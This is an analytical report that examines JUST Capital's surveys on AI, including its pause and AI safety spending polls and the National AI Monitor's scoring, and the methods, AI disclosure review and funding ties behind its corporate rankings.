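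The pause poll, which asked people to choose one body to monitor AI safety, has the opposite problem. A federal agency came first with 23%, ahead of an industry coalition with 18%, and JUST Capital reported "no consensus". A majority for any one body was unlikely because respondents had five to choose from and a "not sure" option. But about half chose a federal agency, a congressional committee or an industry association overseen by Congress, so there was considerable support for some government role. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, JUST Capital's press release, gives 23% as the share of daily AI users who preferred a federal agency, but the full report gives it as the share of all adults.

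JUST Capital asks what share of AI investment should go to safety. In Waves 2 and 3, 59% of the public wanted more than 5%. Whittaker later gave the figure as 64% in his newsletter. Among investors, 57% wanted more than 5% in Wave 1, 49% in Wave 2 and 56% in Wave 3. Leaders tended to favor less, with 66% in Wave 2 and 54% in Wave 3 saying up to 5% was appropriate.

The Wave 1 comparison with leaders is less reliable because, according to the report, the public and investors described what companies should spend, while leaders described what they planned to spend. An executive may believe companies should spend 8% but expect to get only 3% through the next budget. For Waves 2 and 3, JUST Capital describes all three audiences as answering what companies should do. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but leaders' answers can no longer be compared directly with those from Wave 1. The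 Wave 3 report blurs the distinction again when discussing displaced workers. In the key findings, 17% of leaders are "willing to dedicate" over 5% of AI investment, but in the main text the same 17% believe companies "should" do so.

From Wave 2, the safety question also excluded infrastructure from AI investment. For a company that invests $100 million in AI, including $70 million in data centers and chips, 5% is $5 million under the Wave 1 wording but $1.5 million under the Wave 2 wording. Someone with a fixed sum in mind would have to name a higher percentage after the change, yet the share of investors wanting more than 5% fell. JUST Capital called the percentages "roughly stable since Fall 2025" without mentioning that their base had changed.

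Most respondents probably don't have a sum in mind. The head of technology at a medical device maker, interviewed by JUST Capital, described rising investment in safety but added, "I can't give you a percentage". JUST Capital noted in an October 2025 release that leading AI companies had not disclosed what they spend on safety. Members of the public had nothing to compare 5% with, so their answers are best read as "a substantial amount". In the same release, JUST Capital put 5% of AI investment "in the hundreds of billions" of dollars. That would require total investment of at least $4 trillion, but it gave no total.

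### The pause poll

In August 2026, JUST Capital found that 72% of Americans support "pausing or slowing AI development" so that each model release can be evaluated more carefully. Half of these supporters were strongly in favor and half were somewhat in favor. The report doesn't give the exact question, but if respondents saw this wording, the question had two weaknesses.

The wording combined two different policies, slowing AI development and pausing it. The 72% would include someone who wants AI companies to take a few more months over each model but opposes a halt, as well as someone who wants all development to stop tomorrow. The result therefore does not measure how many people support each policy. CBS News separated the two in September and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. JUST Capital mostly uses "a pause" in its report and "a slowdown" in its press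 release, even for the same result on trust.

The wording also gave respondents a reason to say yes, careful evaluation, which is hard to oppose. The summary contains no reason to say no, such as the risk of falling behind China. By contrast, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes showing respondents arguments for and against each policy. JUST Capital asked about five possible downsides, and 40% considered the loss of US technological or military dominance a major problem. But it didn't report asking about the pause again afterwards, so it is unclear how many supporters would have changed their minds.

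More neutral questions suggest that the 72% is somewhat high but not far off. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported almost the same share from an AP-NORC poll in October. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), more than half said that slowing AI development would be good. People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy, but together these polls make majority support for some kind of slowdown credible, though they provide much less evidence about support for a full pause.

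The higher support among daily AI users (78%) is JUST Capital's most surprising finding. These users were also more likely than the public as a whole to say that a pause would increase their trust in AI models (72% against 55%) and to call each of the five downsides a major problem. They may know more about AI and hold stronger views, but people who tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them would produce the same pattern. Asking half the sample whether development should continue at its present speed would help to distinguish between these explanations. A chart caption in the newsletter also wrongly gave support among "power AI-users" as 72%, which was the figure for all adults.

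When asked what a pause should address, 21% of supporters named data privacy and security, 20% named AI safety or loss of control, and 16% named the accuracy of AI's answers. Nearly a quarter named nothing specific. People who support slower development therefore often want better products, and only some are worried about dangerous ones.

### How the monitor calculates its scores

In the National AI Monitor, JUST Capital asks how AI has affected people so far, overall and in five areas of life, and how they feel about the years ahead. Answers run from "very negative" to "very positive". JUST Capital subtracts the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones, giving a score between −100 and +100.

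| Question | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +35 | +37 | +42 |
| Work | +48 | +44 | +47 |
| Customer experience | +21 | +25 | +26 |
| Community | +7 | +12 | +15 |
| Investments | +21 | +24 | +31 |
| Environment | −17 | −12 | −9 |
| Next few years | +15 | +12 | +14 |

Respondents can also answer "I don't know". JUST Capital offers this so that it doesn't record uncertainty as a neutral opinion. This is sensible because someone who has never noticed AI in their community is different from someone who has seen equal good and bad effects. JUST Capital also asks respondents to explain most of their answers in their own words, which gives companies more to act on than a score.

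The problem is that JUST Capital then removes the "I don't know" answers before calculating the percentages. Suppose 30 of 100 people are positive, 15 are neutral, 15 are negative and 40 don't know. The score for all 100 would be 30 − 15 = +15. Among the 60 with an opinion, 50% are positive and 25% are negative, so the published score would be +25.

If 20 of the undecided later become neutral, the score drops to +19, even though the numbers of positive and negative people haven't changed. Many pollsters avoid this by keeping undecided answers in the total, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center does in its *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

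This matters most for investments. When the monitor launched, JUST Capital reported that most Americans did not know whether AI was bringing them financial gains. If 55% had answered "I don't know", the August score of +21 would describe the other 45%, and the score for everyone would be about +9. The rise to +31 by October is harder to attribute to uncertainty alone, because the share of people with an opinion would have had to shrink by about a third. JUST Capital could resolve the question by publishing the "I don't know" share with each score.

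Removing these answers can move a score further from zero but can't turn a negative score positive, so it doesn't explain why the monitor's results are more positive than those of other polls. In Pew's survey, 23% expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years and 31% for the worse. JUST Capital's method would score that as −10, compared with +14 for the monitor's question about the next few years. Quinnipiac also found in September that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

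Whittaker's explanation is that people can feel good about AI in their own lives while worrying about society. Pew's results partly support this, since people were less negative about AI's effect on themselves than on society, though they were still more negative than positive about both. The monitor's questions about present experience may capture benefits that forecasts miss, such as time a chatbot has already saved someone. That would reconcile its high overall score with Pew's results, but it can't explain the monitor's positive score for the years ahead.

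## Tracing how poll results become company scores

JUST Capital applies its polls to companies in two ways. In the yearly ranking, the public's priorities determine how much each part of a company's record counts. In August 2026, JUST Capital also published a review of what companies disclose about AI, based on a separate poll. The quarterly AI survey was not used in the 2026 ranking. AI is not one of the ranking's 17 issues, the weights come from a different survey, and the answers of investors and corporate leaders don't count toward the ranking.

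### How choices become issue weights

In March 2025, Harris asked more than 2,000 adults what they would expect of a just company. Each person answered for two of five groups (workers, customers, communities, the environment and shareholders), picked at random. That produced over 800 answers per group, whereas JUST Capital had previously relied on focus groups with 36 to 40 people. *Ranking Methodology* (2026) explains that JUST Capital staff and Harris sorted the answers into the issues used in earlier years and added codes for anything that didn't fit. All 17 issues kept their old wording.

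Starting from an existing list of issues makes results easier to compare across years, but it can hide a new topic. An answer such as "don't replace people with software" could go under job creation or worker well-being, and AI would then never appear as a separate issue.

In August and September 2025, SSRS showed 2,004 members of its probability panel four of the 17 issues at a time. Each person picked the most and least important of the four, and did this nine times. Someone who sees the living wage, privacy, pollution and local giving might pick the living wage as most important and local giving as least. Those two choices show how the person ranks five of the six possible pairs, all except privacy and pollution. This method, called MaxDiff, also makes people choose between issues, which matters because 70% to 93% of Americans call each of several responsible practices important when asked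 about them separately.

Each person sees an issue only about twice, too seldom for a reliable individual estimate. JUST Capital therefore uses a statistical model (hierarchical Bayes) that combines a person's choices with the pattern among all respondents. In the standard version of such a model, every issue gets a strength, s, and its weight is its share of the total:

weight of issue i = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₇)

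A weight is the probability that someone would pick that issue first from the whole list, so the weights add up to 100%, apart from rounding. If there were only three issues, with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their weights would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Group | Issue weights for 2026 | Sum of issue weights | Separate 100-point question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Living wage 11.5%, well-being and safety 10%, training 7.2%, benefits 7%, inclusive workplace 4.6% | 40.3% | 30% |
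| Customers | Honest communication 7.8%, respectful treatment 6.3%, privacy 5.9%, fair pricing 5.8% | 25.8% | 23% |
| Shareholders and governance | Ethical leadership 9.9%, long-term financial success 3.7% | 13.6% | 19% |
| Communities | US jobs 4.9%, human rights 4.7%, local giving 2.6% | 12.2% | 14% |
| Environment | Pollution 3.1%, sustainability 2.7%, climate 2.1% | 7.9% | 14% |

If all 17 issues mattered equally, each would have a weight of 5.9%, which is privacy's weight. The living wage has 3.7 times the weight of pollution, meaning people are 3.7 times as likely to put the living wage first. This ratio doesn't show that they would accept a large increase in pollution for a small raise.

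The weights can change a lot. According to JUST Capital's *What Leaders Need To Know About How Americans Define Responsible Business*, the weight of a living wage peaked at 21% in 2023. A ten-point lead on wages added 2.1 points to a company's total score then and adds 1.15 now, so a company that pays well could have scored lower relative to others without changing anything.

JUST Capital also linked two smaller changes to AI. Training rose from 6.9% to 7.2%, and privacy moved from tenth place to eighth. But privacy leads fair pricing, in ninth, by only 0.1 points, and training's 0.3-point rise is weak evidence that opinion changed at all, let alone that AI was the cause.

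### How company data become a score

JUST Capital's analysts decide what to measure for each issue. For 2026 they collected 85 kinds of raw data, plus 36 that apply only to certain industries, and combined them into 48 metrics.

JUST Capital converts each measure into a z-score so that hours, dollars and percentages can be compared. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a company is above or below the average. Suppose companies provide 22 hours of training per employee on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A company that provides 32 hours has a z-score of +1. JUST Capital caps z-scores at −3 and +3, then rescales them so that the weakest company gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. If the weakest company's z-score is −2 and the strongest's is +3, the company with 32 hours gets 60. JUST Capital averages the measures into metrics and the metrics into issues, standardizing again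 at each stage.

A score of 90 means a company is nine-tenths of the way from the worst company to the best. JUST Capital incorrectly describes this as "being 90% as good as the leader". For example, if the share of workers earning a living wage ran from 40% at the worst company to 90% at the best, a company with 85% would score 90, but its share would be 94% of the leader's.

In the last step, JUST Capital multiplies each issue score by its weight and adds up the results. A company that scores 80 on the living wage, 50 on privacy and 20 on pollution gets 9.2, 2.95 and 0.62 points for them. The other 14 issues add to the total in the same way.

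The methodology contradicts itself about the separate question in which people divided 100 points among the five groups. In the section "The Rankings Process", JUST Capital states that it also weights each company's group scores by these points. But the formula under "Company Scores and Ranks" uses only the issue weights, as does the summary at the start of the document. The difference could change a company's rank, as two invented companies show:

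| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on every worker issue | 80 | 65 |
| Score on every environmental issue | 30 | 90 |
| Score on all other issues | 60 | 60 |
| Total using the issue weights | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Total using the 100-point question for the groups | 61.8 | 65.7 |

The formula is the better guide because it describes the calculation itself. It covers 20 issues instead of 17, probably because the number was left over from an earlier edition. If the formula is right, the 100-point question doesn't affect the ranking.

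The two questions give different results partly because of how JUST Capital divided up the issues. Workers have five issues and shareholders have two, so if every issue had equal weight, workers would get 29% of the total and shareholders 12%. People dividing points among five groups may also be reluctant to give any group very little, which would raise the environment's share.

### What the analysts' measures leave out

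Appendix C of the methodology lists every measure, and none concerns AI. The privacy measures cover areas such as board oversight, security certifications and whether a company sells user data. The training measures are average hours, tuition support, staff retention and internal hiring. An hour of AI training counts the same as any other hour of training. JUST Capital does use AI to help collect data for the ranking, with human review.

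Fair pricing has no measures, so every company receives the same score for it and it can't affect how companies rank. Its weight is 5.8%, equal to the combined weight of pollution and sustainability.

Other issues are scored with measures that fit them poorly. The public gave 7.8% of the total weight to honest communication with customers about products, services and operations. For companies outside the food industry, half of the score on that issue depends on whether they publish their political donations and lobbying spending on their own websites. That disclosure accounts for 3.9% of the total weight, more than pollution does.

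The analysts' choices affect how much a living wage counts toward a company's score. The issue "pays workers fairly" makes up 11.5% of the total score and has three equally weighted metrics. The estimated share of workers earning a family living wage is one of three measures within one of those metrics, so it accounts for a ninth of the 11.5%, or about 1.3% of the total score. Whether a company discloses a pay equity analysis accounts for a sixth of the 11.5%, or about 1.9% of the total. Both figures ignore the repeated standardization. A respondent who chose "pays workers fairly" was probably thinking of wages rather than whether a company publishes an analysis.

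The wage estimate comes from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that predicts salaries from sources such as job postings, visa filings and online professional profiles. Revelio assumes that everyone works full time, so a cashier who works 20 hours a week can count as earning a living wage even if their actual pay is below it.

Missing information can hurt or help a company's score. JUST Capital treats a company that doesn't publish a parental leave policy as having none. If a company doesn't publish its greenhouse gas emissions, JUST Capital assigns it the industry median, so a company that emits twice the median would score better by not disclosing them. JUST Capital introduced a more "neutral" treatment of missing data for 2026. The main text still describes using the industry maximum for emissions, but Appendix C lists the median.

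### The AI disclosure review

The second route began with a poll in which Americans ranked their priorities for AI, almost certainly the March 2026 survey of 2,012 adults. It produced 14 issues. JUST Capital turned these into nine yes-or-no items, drawing on existing standards and companies' feedback, and checked them against public information on 1,002 companies. In JUST Capital's *Responsible AI Data Points* (2026), a feedback form for companies, the nine items cover only seven issues:

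| Issue | Item that earns a yes | Companies with a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge | Board oversight of AI | 26% |
| Keep humans in charge | AI policy that mentions human oversight | 14% |
| Protect personal data | AI policy that mentions protecting personal data | 23% |
| Protect personal data | Commitment against mass surveillance or misuse of data | 1% |
| Invest in workers' skills | AI training for employees | 13% |
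| Prevent harm and deception | AI policy that addresses harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |
| Promote economic opportunity | AI investments in communities | 9% |
| Create internal accountability | Senior executive responsible for AI | 7% |
| Support workers affected by AI layoffs | Public link between AI and changes in the workforce | 5% |

JUST Capital found that 498 companies disclosed none of the nine items and another 244 disclosed exactly one. Salesforce was the only company to disclose all nine. Companies disclosed about 1.1 items on average, and industry averages ranged from 2.04 in technology to 0.28 in construction and materials.

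A yes means that JUST Capital found a public statement that met its deliberately broad criteria, not that the company follows its policy or that the policy is good. A company marked no may have strict internal rules that it hasn't published, or may hardly use AI. The review therefore supports the claim that disclosure is rare, but not the claim that half of large companies have no safeguards.

Some items also measure something other than the issue they represent. Board oversight of AI counts toward keeping humans in charge, but a board can discuss AI every quarter while the company lets software reject job applicants without human review. For 119 companies, board oversight was the only item marked "yes".

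The jobs item is the clearest mismatch. A company gets a yes if, within the past year, it has publicly linked layoffs, eliminated roles or new AI jobs to its use of AI. A company that dismissed 2,000 people, publicly named AI as the reason and offered them nothing would get a yes. One that retrained all 2,000 and kept its workforce unchanged would get a no, because it would have no change to attribute to AI. The item is a defensible measure of openness, since outsiders can't study job losses that companies don't explain, but it could score a company that gives workers no support above one that retrains them.

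JUST Capital already asks better questions about support. Its newsletter reported that in Wave 3, 64% of the public expected companies to give advance notice of workforce changes, but only 27% of corporate leaders reported giving notice of AI-driven layoffs. A yes-or-no item on advance notice would much better reflect what people want.

The seven issues also omit the use of AI for advances in health, education and engineering, which the public ranked as a high priority. No item covers the electricity that data centers use, either. In Wave 2, 77% of the public wanted companies to pay the full electricity costs of new AI infrastructure, according to JUST Capital.

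An earlier review suggests that the ranking's leaders disclose more. JUST Capital examined six large AI and cloud companies and 104 others that did well on its broader measures. Half of these 110 companies disclosed board involvement in AI risks, and 39 had formal AI training programs. Companies that disclose more may be more responsible, but they may also have larger reporting departments. JUST Capital concedes that policy measures can favor large companies and that it has no meaningful way to correct for this.

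The AI items are due to enter the 2027 rankings. JUST Capital wrote in the feedback form that they "will be incorporated" into the methodology, and in its newsletter that it plans to incorporate them. Neither document gives their weight or states whether AI will become a separate issue. If AI training became a fifth equal measure within the existing training issue, it would account for about 1.4% of the total at current weights. A new AI issue of average importance would account for 5.6%, but JUST Capital would first need to include it in the MaxDiff exercise.

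### Criticism from academics, labor and conservatives

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters of corporate responsibility and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to how the raters measured the same topic, 38% to which topics they included and 6% to how they weighted them. JUST Capital was not among the six. Public opinion directly determines only the weights in its scores, so if the same pattern holds, the analysts' measures affect a company's rank far more than the MaxDiff survey does.

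More disclosure doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because raters still have to interpret the policies a company publishes. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more.

Many of JUST Capital's measures record whether a company has published something, but others use injury rates, emissions and fines, so the criticism that it rewards disclosure over conduct is only partly fair. The data on fines comes from Violation Tracker, a database run by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, so companies can't improve it by writing a better report. However, a fine can come years after the offense.

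From a labor perspective, the most obvious gap is that no measure covers union recognition or collective bargaining, although a labor-law penalty could appear among the general fines. JUST Capital (2026) named Starbucks the leader in travel and leisure despite the company's long dispute with its baristas' union. The method does address gig work. DoorDash, Instacart, Lyft and Uber received lower worker scores because they published no policies for gig workers comparable to those for employees.

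Conservatives use the term "woke capitalism" for companies that promote progressive causes. Whittaker (2023) responded in *Companies are following the public's agenda, not politics–and it's paying off* that companies were investing in issues the public cares about. The weights partly support him, since wages rank first and climate commitments last. The measures are easier to criticize, because a third of the score for long-term financial success depends on the racial and gender diversity of the board and none of it on profits or returns. There may be a case for including diversity, but JUST Capital did not ask the public whether it should count.

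### Funding and independence

JUST Capital accepts money from companies and has sought support from those it ranks. It also sells Just Intelligence, a service that lets companies study their results and compare themselves with competitors. According to JUST Capital's *Announcing the Release of the 2025 Ranking of America’s Most JUST Companies* (2025), all ranked companies received the standard features with the 2025 rankings, while other features, such as a chatbot, are for paying subscribers. The August report on AI disclosure ends by directing companies to the service.

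Several JUST Capital directors have ties to ranked companies. Besides Schulman, Verizon's chief executive, the board includes a second Verizon executive, the chair of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and a former Starbucks chief executive. These ties don't prove favoritism, and Ciena, not Verizon, ranked first in their industry in 2026.

JUST Capital denies being a "pay-to-play" organization and says no funding has ever affected its rankings. In 2022 it set up an Independent Rankings Council of outside experts, partly because it was beginning to seek money from the companies it ranks. JUST Capital's *Objectivity* describes separate teams for rating companies and for working with them, and calls the organization's commitment to objectivity "a work in progress".

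For at least 12 weeks before publication, directors may not see the rankings or discuss who is in the top 100. This rule also guards against investors on the board, such as Jones, using the results early. As an exception, staff may tell directors the names of top-ranked companies under a confidentiality agreement so that directors can help with the announcement and marketing.

The blackout protects the results better than the method. A committee of the board reviews the methodology, helps approve data sources and may revise the metrics. Companies also influence the method. JUST Capital announced changes to the 2026 rankings after companies asked for more "actionable insights", and cut its data points from 236 to 85. It gave sensible reasons, including closer checking of each data point. But JUST Capital sells companies advice on their scores, which gives it an incentive to prefer measures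 they can easily improve, and publishing a policy is usually easier than raising wages.

JUST Capital also leaves the ranks and scores of the bottom 10% of companies, about 93, off its website because it does not believe that calling them out advances its mission. This spares potential customers embarrassment, but the public doesn't get information about the companies that score worst on the public's own priorities. Outsiders could test whether money affects the ranking by comparing paying and non-paying companies of similar size in the same industry, but JUST Capital would first have to publish a list of who pays.
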